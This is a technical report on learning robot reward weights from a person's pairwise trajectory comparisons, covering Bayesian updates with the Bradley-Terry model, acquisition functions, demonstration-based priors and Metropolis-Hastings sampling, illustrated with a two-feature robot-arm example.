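# Learning reward weights by active preference queries and MCMC sampling

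## The problem and the loop in outline

Preference-based reward learning is a way to learn what a person wants from a machine, such as a robot arm, a car or a simulated character, by asking them to compare examples of its behaviour. The machine's designers express the goal as a reward function, which gives every behaviour a number, higher for better, and planning software then searches for behaviour with a high number. In the version described here, the reward function has a known form with a few unknown weights. A program keeps a probability distribution over those weights, uses it to choose the next comparison, and updates it after each answer.

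### Why ask for comparisons

Writing a reward function by hand is hard. For example, people who work beside a robot arm want it to move quickly but also to keep away from them. Few could say how many centimetres of clearance they would give up for a little more speed, and whatever ratio they chose would apply in every situation the arm met, including ones nobody had foreseen. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) calls it impractical for designers to program the desired behaviour across an exhaustive range of scenarios.

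The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations. Demonstrations are hard to give on a robot with many joints. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) points out that people cannot coordinate seven degrees of freedom at a time. A car has far fewer controls, but a person can only demonstrate how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to be more timid than their own driving. It also cites an earlier study by Bıyık in which people facing risk were consistently too cautious or too bold. A learner that treats such demonstrations as nearly optimal will infer a reward that reflects people's habits rather than what they want.

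A third option is to ask for a score ("rate the safety of this manoeuvre from 1 to 10"). Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) state in *APReL*, a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, that ratings take more mental effort than comparisons, though they do not test the claim there. It is plausible, because to give scores a person must keep a stable private scale in mind, which comparing two visible options does not require.

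A comparison demands less of the person and gives less back. If the program expects the answer "A" with probability p, the uncertainty that the answer can resolve is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which peaks at exactly one bit when p is one half. At p = 0.9 it is already down to about 0.47, and some of that is wavering on the person's part, which reveals nothing about the weights. Ten answers can therefore single out at best one possibility among 1,024 equally likely ones, and they do so only if every question was a coin toss beforehand and every answer was free of error. A demonstration is much richer, since (as Bıyık notes) it attaches an action to every state along the way. This is the whole case for choosing questions carefully. Ten questions with predictable answers leave the program about where it started.

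### The terms, and a two-feature example

A trajectory ξ is a finite sequence of states and actions. For the arm, these are its joint positions and motor commands at each instant over a few seconds. Features are numbers that summarise a trajectory, and φ(ξ) is the list of them. Sadigh's driving experiments used five, covering the edge of the road, the lane, speed, heading and the distance to another car. A feature can be a sum over time steps or some other function of the trajectory, such as the minimum distance to a person during a movement.

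The linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ).

The loop learns only the vector w, which holds the reward weights. The reward is linear in the features, but a feature may itself be any function of the movement. Sadigh's road-edge feature, for example, falls off exponentially with the square of the distance. Linearity is still a strong assumption. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues describe a robot that plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, which different people rank differently. A linear reward would need something like a separate distance feature for each target, while a non-linear one could use just the speed and angle of the shot. The linear model therefore still requires design by hand, but of the features rather than the weights. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, the loop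 cannot learn it, however many questions the person answers.

The following sections use the example of a robot arm with two features, speed and clearance from people, in arbitrary units. The true w could lie anywhere in a plane, but to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume only four weight vectors are possible: (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8).

A query is one question to the person, here a pair of trajectories A and B. In the first query A exceeds B by 3 in speed and falls short of it by 3 in clearance. The feature difference is

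ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) = (3, −3).

Because the reward is linear, R(A) − R(B) = w·ψ, so the separate features of A and B drop out. A might have features (7, 2) and B (4, 5), or A might have (5, 1) and B (2, 4); the linear model treats the two queries as the same. The four candidates give these reward differences:

| Reward weights w | What they express | w·ψ | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | only speed counts | 3 | A |
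| (0.6, 0.8) | both count, clearance somewhat more | 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6 | B, narrowly |
| (0, 1) | only clearance counts | −3 | B |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | clearance is good, speed is bad | −1.8 − 2.4 = −4.2 | B |

In the full plane, the line w·ψ = 0 separates the weights that favour A from those that favour B. For this query, speed and clearance have equal weight on that line. Each answer shifts probability towards one side of such a line, or of a plane or hyperplane when there are more than two features.

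All four vectors have length 1. Doubling w doubles every reward without changing any ranking, so Sadigh restricts w to the unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1. Length does matter once answers are noisy, because a larger w·ψ then means a more predictable answer.

Learning starts from a prior, p(w), the distribution over weights before any answer. Sadigh spreads it evenly over the unit ball; in the example each candidate gets ¼. The prior can also contain earlier evidence, and Bıyık builds his from a few demonstrations before the first comparison. Next comes the response model, the assumed probability of each answer given the query and the weights. Write y = +1 if the person picks A and y = −1 if they pick B. People hesitate and slip, so the model assigns probabilities, normally by a logistic curve in w·ψ. With the answer fixed and w left to vary, the same expression P(y | ψ,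 w) is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihoods into the posterior, the distribution over weights after n answers:

p(w | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(w) · P(y₁ | ψ₁, w) · … · P(yₙ | ψₙ, w).

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". Writing the likelihood as a product assumes that, given the weights, each answer depends only on its own query. Someone who tires or changes their mind halfway through violates that assumption.

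Active collection uses the current posterior to choose each query, whereas passive collection chooses queries without it, for instance at random or from a list drawn up in advance. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes active collection as choosing each query based on the previous queries and the person's answers to them. Suppose a few answers have nearly ruled out (1, 0) in the example. Asking the first query again would provide little information, since the three remaining candidates all favour B. An active method would look for a more useful query, such as a pair with equal clearance and different speeds, because (0.6, 0.8) favours the faster trajectory and (−0.6, 0.8) the slower.

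### The loop

In pseudocode, active learning of reward weights looks like this:

```
given: features φ, prior p(w), response model P(y | ψ, w),
       a source of trajectory pairs, sample size M, a stopping rule

D ← empty list
W ← M samples from the prior
repeat
    for each candidate pair (A, B):
        ψ ← φ(A) − φ(B)
        score(A, B) ← acquisition function of ψ and W
    show the person the pair with the highest score
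    y ← +1 if the person picks A, −1 if the person picks B
    add (ψ, y) to D
    W ← M samples from p(w | D), by MCMC
until the stopping rule holds
return W
```

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples from a distribution using a random walk that requires only the distribution's unnormalised density. Metropolis-Hastings is the standard algorithm. The acquisition function scores and ranks candidate queries before the person sees one.

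| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sample weights | prior, response model, all answers so far | M weight vectors, densest where the posterior is high |
| Score queries | the M vectors and the ψ of each candidate pair | one number per pair |
| Show the best pair | the scores | two trajectories on a screen or a robot |
| Record the answer | the person's choice | y = +1 or −1 |
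| Update | ψ and y | the posterior with one more factor |
| Repeat or stop | the new samples, the remaining budget | another query, or the final samples |

The update takes almost no computation, since it only adds one line to a list and one factor to the product above. MCMC works without the constant that would make the product integrate to 1, so there is no need to compute it. Most of the computation goes into sampling and searching for the next pair. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies this as the loop's practical weakness, because every query needs a new optimisation and sampler run, and the person has to wait while queries are generated one after another.

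Sadigh's thesis also prints the loop as an algorithm, but the line that computes the update factor contains an error. It multiplies the exponential by the answer, whereas the formula in the text correctly multiplies the exponent. When the answer is −1, the printed line produces a negative density.

The pseudocode doesn't specify where the pairs come from. The APReL library searches a set of trajectories prepared beforehand, whereas Sadigh's program constructs new ones by continuous optimisation. In her version, both trajectories in a pair share a scenario, meaning the same starting state and the same movements by everyone else on the road. Otherwise, the person might prefer A only because traffic was lighter.

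The loop is also greedy. It picks the query that looks best for the next answer alone, although a different query might set up a better one later. Planning the whole sequence of queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh give this as the reason that the published techniques optimize only one query at a time.

The loop outputs a set of sampled weight vectors, not a behaviour. To move the arm, a planner still has to take a single vector from the samples, such as their mean, and search for a trajectory with a high reward under it. The spread of the samples shows how precisely the answers have determined the weights, which a single best-fitting vector could not show.

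### Where the loop came from

Choosing an observation for what it is likely to teach is an old idea in statistics. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it should add between prior and posterior, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the criterion now called expected information gain to that proposal. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley later made the idea part of a general theory of Bayesian experimental design, which he set out in a 1972 review. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists the ingredients as a prior over the unknown quantity and a simulator of possible outcomes for each design. Here the unknown is w, the design is the query, the outcome is the answer, and the response model serves as the simulator. Repeating the cycle after each observation gives Bayesian adaptive design. *Characterizing the robustness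 of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) describes it in nearly the same terms as the pseudocode above: starting from a prior, updating by Bayes' rule, and picking the next input with the highest expected utility.

The method's other source is preference elicitation, the study of how to recover what someone values from their choices. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) restated inverse reinforcement learning as a preference elicitation problem and obtained a posterior over an agent's preferences. In December 2011, Sanner gave a workshop talk on Bayesian learning of utilities from pairwise choices, *Exact Bayesian Pairwise Preference Learning and Inference on the Uniform Convex Polytope* (Sanner, 2012).

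In the closest forerunner, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked a simulated expert to compare pairs of short trajectories from a common starting state, sampled a posterior by a form of MCMC, and used the samples to select the next pair. In their tests, active selection could be substantially more efficient than random selection. Their method already had most of the loop, but its posterior covered the parameters of a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, rather than reward weights. The expert preferred whichever trajectory was closer to what a target policy would have done. A policy fits the task it was learned on, whereas a planner can use a reward function to work out new behaviour when the surroundings change.

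Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, instead placed the distribution over continuous reward weights and synthesised the trajectories. They approximated the integral over the posterior with an average over M sampled weight vectors. This makes a query's score a smooth function of the starting state and the controls, so an optimiser can follow its gradient to a pair of trajectories that obeys the system's dynamics. In simulated driving, their method approached the true weights faster than versions without active choice or without synthesis.

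Their acquisition function was volume removal, which scores a query by how much unnormalised posterior mass its answer is expected to remove. Bıyık and others later found cases where volume removal fails and introduced information gain, which is Lindley's criterion, to this line of work as a replacement.

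## Turning an answer into an updated posterior

### One factor per answer

Suppose the person sees the first query of the two-feature example, ψ = (3, −3), and picks A, the faster trajectory that passes closer to people. Since the posterior is the prior times one likelihood factor per answer, the program only has to multiply the current posterior by the newest factor:

pₙ(w) ∝ pₙ₋₁(w) · P(yₙ | ψₙ, w).

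*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the update both as this single step and as the full product.

Unlike in an opinion poll, choosing the questions deliberately does not bias the result, so no correction for the selection is necessary, provided the response model is right. Each round contributes two factors to the likelihood: the probability that the program asks this query given the earlier answers, and the probability of the answer given the query and w. The program chooses without access to the true w, so the first factor is the same for every candidate w and cancels.

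### The logistic response model

The usual response model is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of picking A

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) leaves only the reward difference w·ψ, and one formula covers both answers:

P(y | ψ, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y w·ψ)), with y = +1 for A and −1 for B.

(Many of the papers write I for the answer.) With more than two trajectories, the denominator has one exponential for each.

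The formula follows from assuming that the person perceives each reward with a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and picks whichever reward looks larger. A different error distribution would give a different curve. Another argument derives the exponential form from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. However, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that this axiom does not force the exponential form when there are only two options, as there are here. So for pairwise queries, the logistic curve is more a convenient convention than a law of behaviour.

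In the example, the four candidates start at ¼ each and the answer is A:

| Reward weights w | w·ψ | Likelihood of A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.70 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1) | −3 | 0.047 | 0.03 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −4.2 | 0.015 | 0.01 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.369, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The candidate (0.6, 0.8) keeps about a quarter of the probability even though it favours B, because a person with those weights would still pick A about one time in three. Before the answer, the program gave A a probability of 0.34 (the mean of the four likelihoods). B, the more likely answer, would have given posterior probabilities of 0.02, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.37, nearly eliminating (1, 0) but doing little to distinguish the other three.

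### Scale and consistency

The formula has a hidden setting. A more general version includes a rationality coefficient β, which expresses how consistently the person picks the option with the higher reward:

P(y | ψ, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β y w·ψ)).

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that choices go from completely random to always optimal as β increases from zero to infinity. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1.

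The answers can't determine both β and w, because only the product βw enters the formula. Someone with weights w and β = 2 has the same answer probabilities as someone with weights 2w and β = 1, so collecting more answers does not help. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature (the inverse of β) is vacuous unless the reward scale is fixed.

Fixing the scale of w solves the problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this for non-negative weights by requiring them to sum to one, so that the answers determine the weights and temperature separately. The feature differences must also span the whole space. If every query in the example had a ψ proportional to (3, −3), the answers could determine only w₁ − w₂, whatever the constraint.

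Most of this literature uses the unit ball, which is a weaker constraint. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) imposes it "for uniqueness", but w and w/2 both lie in the ball and rank all trajectories identically. Removing that ambiguity requires fixing the length of w.

Restricting w to the ball makes its distribution proper. Without a bound, a uniform prior over the plane has infinite mass, and the answers may not fix this. After the answer A, the likelihood of (c, 0) rises towards 1 as c grows, so the posterior mass is infinite too. Inside the ball, with β set to 1, the direction of w represents the trade-off between features and its length represents consistency, up to a limit.

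That ceiling depends on the units of the features. For a given query, w·ψ cannot exceed the length of ψ. In the example the length is 4.24, so the most decisive person the model can represent picks A with probability 0.986. If both features are measured in units ten times larger, ψ becomes (0.3, −0.3) and the maximum probability falls to 0.60. The answer A then moves the four candidates' probabilities from 0.25 each to only 0.30, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21. The person and the trajectories are the same, but the program now treats every answer as little better than a coin toss. When the posterior hardly moves, a builder should check the feature scaling before blaming the queries.

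Setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. With β = 1, picking A multiplies the odds of (1, 0) against (0, 1) by e³, about 20. With β = 3, the factor is e⁹, about 8,100, so one mistaken answer can leave the true weights with almost no posterior probability. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from simulations and a user study, that overestimating people's rationality can make the learned reward much less accurate. Fitting β to real data for each type of feedback improved learning, even when people deviated systematically from the model.

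*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that such a fit needs a calibration reward function, one known in advance. For instance, one could tell people exactly what to aim for and count their mistakes. If they err once in 20 on pairs whose rewards differ by 3, then β = ln(19)/3, or about 0.98.

The coefficient β can also vary from answer to answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for language models trained on human comparisons, to weight answers by their expected reliability. The same weighting applies directly here, since an answer with β = 0 has likelihood ½ under every w and leaves the posterior unchanged.

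### The surrogate and its side effects

Many implementations do not use the logistic factor in the sampler. Sadigh replaced it with

f(y, ψ, w) = min(1, exp(y w·ψ)),

and Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use the same surrogate. Her reason was speed. She starts the random walk at the posterior's peak, and with logistic factors finding the peak takes a convex optimisation. The surrogate always has a peak at w = 0, since every factor equals 1 there, so the walk can start at zero. With a handful of features that optimisation is a small job, and the saving is modest.

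Both functions are log-concave, meaning their logarithms are concave functions of w. The logarithm of the logistic factor is −log(1 + exp(−y w·ψ)). Its matrix of second derivatives is −P(1 − P)ψψᵀ, where P is the likelihood of the answer, and this is never positive in any direction. The logarithm of the surrogate is min(0, y w·ψ), which is concave because it is the minimum of two linear functions. The uniform prior is also log-concave because its logarithm is constant on a convex set. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and sums of concave functions are concave, so the posterior is log-concave however many answers it contains. It therefore has no separate peaks at which a random walk could get trapped.

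Making the response model more forgiving of mistaken answers can make the log-likelihood non-concave. The *Survey* describes an alternative in which the person follows the logistic model 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. The likelihood is then 0.05 + 0.9P, which is always at least 0.05, so one mistaken answer can shift the odds between two candidates by at most a factor of 19. But the logarithm of this likelihood levels off for weights that strongly contradict the answer, and it is not concave in that region.

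The surrogate has a different defect. Its values for the two possible answers do not sum to one:

| Reward weights w | Logistic, A | Logistic, B | Surrogate, A | Surrogate, B | Surrogate sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.050 | 1.050 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.354 | 0.646 | 0.549 | 1 | 1.549 |
| (0, 1) | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.050 | 1 | 1.050 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 1 | 1.015 |

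The surrogate equals the logistic likelihood times 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|), a factor between 1 and 2. This factor is also the sum in the last column. It is largest for weights that give the two trajectories nearly equal reward, so the surrogate favours those weights. After the answer A, the surrogate posterior is 0.62, 0.34, 0.03 and 0.01, compared with 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01 for the logistic posterior.

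The surrogate's error is small for one answer but multiplies over several. After n answers, the surrogate overweights the region around w = 0 by a factor of up to 2ⁿ relative to weights that strongly favor one option in every query. It also gives the same density to all weights that agree with every answer, whereas the logistic model gives higher density to those that make the answers more probable. The distortion near zero matters less with many features, because a small ball around the origin then contains very little of the weight space's volume.

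The surrogate has larger consequences if the program also uses it to score queries. Sadigh's form of volume removal averages 1 − P(y | ψ, w) over the samples for each of the two answers and uses the smaller average as the score. With logistic likelihoods, the example query scores 0.34. A useless query that shows the same trajectory twice has ψ = 0 and scores 0.5, so the program would choose it over the example query. With the surrogate, the example query scores 0.24 and the useless one scores 0, because its surrogate value is 1 for both answers.

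Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that identical trajectories maximise volume removal. Their proof assumes that the answer probabilities sum to one, but the surrogate's values don't. Two programs described as using volume removal can therefore behave in opposite ways. Sadigh's guarantee for greedy volume removal also assumes that the probabilities sum to one. She states the guarantee for the logistic update, but her published algorithm multiplies by the surrogate.

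The surrogate also distorts information gain, though less severely, giving 0.58 bits for the example query when the true value is 0.53. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* uses the same symbol for the logistic model and the surrogate, so anyone implementing its formulas has to decide which one to use in the score. It is safer to score with the logistic model and use the surrogate, if at all, only in the sampler.

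### Reweighting old samples or drawing new ones

In the example, the posterior is four numbers, and updating it means multiplying and dividing. In the full plane, the program has only sampled vectors. It can keep the old vectors and multiply each one's weight by the new likelihood, or discard them and draw new ones from the updated posterior.

Reweighting takes almost no computation, but it leaves fewer samples contributing meaningfully to the estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, 1/Σvᵢ², where the vᵢ are the normalised sample weights. Four equally weighted vectors have an effective size of 4. After the answer A, the sample weights are 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, and the effective size is about 1.8. If the program repeated the query and the person picked A again, it would drop to about 1.3. Better questions reduce the effective size faster. If every answer were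 error-free and halved the set of plausible reward weights, only about one of 1,000 samples from the prior would remain plausible after ten answers.

Reweighting also can't produce a vector that was not in the original sample, even if it would fit the answer better. For example, the weights (0.8, −0.6), which describe someone who likes speed and dislikes clearance, give A a likelihood of 0.985, higher than any of the four candidates do.

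Drawing new samples avoids both problems but requires another sampler run after each answer. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, runs MCMC from scratch on all the data at every step. The program has to keep all past answers, since each density evaluation multiplies all the factors again. With a linear reward, storing 100 answers about five features takes only 500 numbers and 100 signs.

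The burden grows when the reward model is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that its recursive update needs no stored queries and takes much less time than an MCMC baseline of similar accuracy, which it describes as a major advantage. With a linear reward model, the program can reweight the existing samples while the effective sample size stays above some threshold, such as half the number of samples, and redraw them when it falls below.

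### When the person sees no difference

So far the person has had to pick A or B even if the two look the same. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues add a third answer, "About Equal", with a threshold δ ≥ 0 for the smallest difference the person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

The three probabilities sum to one, and setting δ = 0 reduces them to the logistic model. The third probability is a constant times two log-concave functions of w, so the posterior stays log-concave.

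The paper's experiments all use δ = 1. At that value, a person comparing two trajectories with equal rewards answers "About Equal" only 46% of the time. If the person gives that answer to the example query, the probabilities of the four candidates change from ¼ each to 0.15, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05. This favours the candidate nearest to indifference, (0.6, 0.8), which neither A nor B could have singled out. Like β, the threshold δ depends on how the features are scaled, because it is measured against w·ψ. An appendix extends the method to learn a δ that differs between people.

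In Bıyık, Losey and colleagues' simulations, the extra option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. Some of that reduction follows almost by definition, since a simulated person who would have guessed can now decline to. The simulations do not show whether real people use the option as the formula assumes, and the paper's user studies that compared ways of choosing queries offered only A or B.

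### Choosing the prior

With few answers, the prior still matters, and a uniform prior over the unit ball favors long weight vectors. In five dimensions, half of the ball's volume lies at lengths above 0.87. With β fixed, longer vectors mean more consistent answers, so the prior gives high probability to people being nearly as consistent as the model allows.

A prior borrowed from other people has a bigger influence. In her user study, Sadigh started every participant from the same reference distribution and asked each one ten questions. Most ended up with very similar weights. She attributes this to limits of the features and the simulator, but the shared prior could also explain it, since ten binary answers may not be enough to move the estimated weights away from it.

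Demonstrations offer a prior specific to the person. This is the idea of DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues. They treat a demonstrated trajectory ξ as more likely the higher its reward, with its own coefficient β_D, and start the query loop from

p₀(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(β_D w · Σ φ(ξ)),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations. Take one demonstration with features (4, 2) and β_D = 0.5. The four candidates then start at 0.41, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.04 instead of ¼ each, so the demonstration has already made a dislike of speed improbable. A small β_D keeps the prior vague, which suits clumsy demonstrations. The later paper by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues uses 0.02 by default and 0.2 for a simulated demonstrator free of human error.

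The formula omits the divisor of a full likelihood, which is the sum of exp(β_D w·φ) over all the trajectories the person could have shown. Because that sum depends on w, omitting it makes the prior sensitive to where each feature's zero is set. If both features in the example are measured from a zero ten units lower, the same demonstration has features (14, 12), and the candidates start at 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 and almost 0. Comparisons are unaffected because ψ is a difference. A prior built this way should at least use features centred on typical trajectories.

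Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in simulation on driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. They gave the learner zero, one or three demonstrations, followed by queries chosen by volume removal, and repeated each condition eight times. They measured progress with the alignment metric, the mean cosine similarity between sampled and true weights.

| Task | Queries needed after one demonstration | Queries needed without one to reach the same alignment |
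|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch reaching | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration thus saved between 10 and 25 questions. The figures 30 and 35 exceed the paper's stated run length of 25 queries, and its main text does not explain the difference. The demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true weights, so the savings are probably larger than a person using a joystick would achieve.

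Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. They helped on the lander task, but on the driving task they helped only during the first ten or so answers. On the Fetch task they did worse than a single demonstration, though still better than none. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations on that task, since several poor ones concentrate the prior on the wrong reward weights. Work discussed later in this report corrects such priors for features that are hard to learn from demonstrations.

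The paper tests two further ways to learn more from each question. One is to ask for a ranking instead of a single favourite. Ranking three trajectories taught the learner as much as picking the best of five. The other is to keep the demonstration on screen as an extra option and replace it with any new trajectory the person prefers. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. On the lander, ten such queries then matched about 20 ordinary ones, compared with about 15 when the demonstration was good.

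In the user study, 15 people trained a physical Fetch arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 queries. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not reach for the goal, because it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each query. The study shows that adding comparisons to demonstrations helps real users, but it does not show how many queries a real person's demonstration saves, because it had no condition with queries alone.

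If both demonstrations and preference queries are available, the demonstrations should come first. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove that, when queries are chosen by information gain, this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. This is because earlier demonstrations can inform the choice of queries, while a demonstration is equally useful whenever it arrives. In their simulations with one demonstration and 15 queries, the advantage was consistent but small.

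## Drawing reward weights by MCMC

Given a prior and a list of answers, the program can compute the posterior density at any weight vector, up to a constant, by multiplying a few numbers. Quantities that depend on the whole distribution, such as its mean or the probability that the person will pick A in a new query, are much harder to compute because they are integrals over the unit ball.

### Why samples are enough

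After the first answer, the likelihood averages exactly ½ under a uniform prior, whatever the query, because the likelihoods of A at w and at −w add up to one and the ball is symmetric about zero. After the second answer, the integrand is a product of two logistic curves in different directions, and its integral has no convenient formula.

With two features, a grid works well. A hundred points per axis requires 10,000 density evaluations, which a computer finishes almost instantly. With five features, the same resolution takes ten billion evaluations, and the program has to repeat them after every answer.

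Sampling avoids the grid because the loop needs only averages of functions of w over the posterior, including the mean weights, the predicted probability of an answer, and the acquisition functions. SAS's *Introduction to Bayesian Analysis Procedures* explains that the average of a function over posterior samples approximates its expected value. For M independent samples, the standard error is the function's standard deviation divided by √M, regardless of the number of features. A probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its standard error is at most 0.05 with 100 independent samples and 0.016 with 1,000.

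Volume removal doesn't strictly require samples. Sadigh notes that efficient algorithms exist for integrating log-concave functions, and one of them could compute the removed volume. She uses samples to keep the score differentiable.

### The Metropolis-Hastings walk

The basic algorithm comes from physics, where Metropolis and colleagues published it in 1953. Hastings generalised it in 1970. Let π(w) be the unnormalised posterior density: the product of all likelihood factors inside the unit ball (times the prior, if it is not uniform) and zero outside. From the current vector w, each step goes as follows:

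1. Propose a new vector v by adding a random step to w, usually drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero.
2. Compute the ratio r = π(v)/π(w).
3. If r is at least 1, move to v. Otherwise draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and move only if u < r.
4. Record the current vector, whether or not it changed, and repeat.

The true posterior density is π(w)/Z, where Z is the integral of π over the ball. Both densities in the ratio have the same Z, so it cancels:

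(π(v)/Z) / (π(w)/Z) = π(v)/π(w).

The walk therefore never needs the integral that was so hard to compute.

Take the two-feature example after the answer A to ψ = (3, −3), now with a uniform prior over the whole unit disc. The density at w is the logistic likelihood of A. Suppose the walk starts at (0.6, 0.8) and makes three proposals:

| Current w | Density | Proposal v | Density | Ratio | Outcome |
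|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.354 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.711 | 2.01 | move |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.711 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.500 | 0.70 | move with probability 0.70 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.500 | (0.9, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | stay |

The first proposal gives speed more weight, which fits the answer better, so the walk always accepts it. The second fits worse, but the walk still accepts it if u is, say, 0.41. Without such downhill moves, the walk would only climb to the peak and stay there. The third proposal has a squared length of 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, so it lies outside the disc, where the prior is zero. The walk therefore rejects it, even though its likelihood would be 0.711, higher than the current 0.500, and records the current weights again. The record is now (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.5), (0.7, 0.7), (0.7, 0.7).

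Leaving out the repeated entry is an easy mistake, and it distorts the results. For example, if only (0.8, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7) were possible and each step proposed the other, the correct shares would be 59% and 41%. A program that recorded only the accepted moves would alternate between the two and report 50% each.

Another shortcut, redrawing any proposal that falls outside the ball until one lands inside, biases the samples. The walk then visits each point in proportion to π(w) times the probability that a proposal from that point lands inside the ball. For small steps, that probability is about one half near the surface, so long vectors are sampled too rarely. The error is substantial with five features because most of the ball's volume is near the surface.

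In code, it is better to work with logarithms, as the University of Helsinki's *Markov chain Monte Carlo basics* advises for numerical stability. A product of many likelihoods can become too small for the computer to represent, while a sum of their logarithms does not have this problem. With logarithms, the walk looks like this:

```
w ← starting vector inside the ball
L ← log π(w)
repeat T times:
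    v ← w + random step
    if length(v) ≤ 1:
        Lv ← log π(v)
        if log(uniform(0, 1)) < Lv − L:
            w ← v
            L ← Lv
    record w
```

### Why the walk settles on the posterior

The acceptance rule satisfies a condition called detailed balance. According to TU Delft's *Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling*, this means that the probability of being at one point and moving to a second equals the probability of being at the second and moving to the first.

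Let q be the probability density of proposing v from w. For a normal step centred on the current point, it is the same in both directions. The flow from w to v is then

π(w) · q · min(1, π(v)/π(w)) = q · min(π(w), π(v)),

and swapping w and v leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Between (0.8, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), for instance, the downhill flow is proportional to 0.711 × 0.703 = 0.500 and the uphill flow to 0.500 × 1. If a large crowd of walkers were already spread according to the posterior, every flow would be matched by an equal flow back, so the spread would stay as it was.

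The posterior is therefore a stationary distribution of the walk. The walk also converges to it from any starting point if it can eventually reach every region of positive density, which normal steps inside a ball ensure. This result doesn't establish how quickly the walk converges. Hastings's generalisation allows proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. It multiplies r by the ratio of the reverse proposal density to the forward one.

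### Choosing better steps

How quickly the random walk explores the distribution depends mostly on the size and shape of its steps. Tiny steps are almost always accepted, but n steps of size s move the walk only about s√n. Large steps are mostly rejected because they land where the density is low or outside the ball. SAS's *The MCMC Procedure* notes that the acceptance rate is closely related to a random walk's efficiency, but that a high rate is not in itself good. The usual target acceptance rates are about 44% for a single parameter and about 23% for many.

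Answers also make the posterior narrower in some directions than in others. Suppose several queries have narrowed down the trade-off between speed and clearance, so that the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.05 in that direction and 0.4 in another. If the sampler proposes steps of the same typical size in every direction, they must be about 0.05 long to be accepted often enough. The random walk then needs roughly (0.4/0.05)² = 64 steps to move 0.4 in the wide direction.

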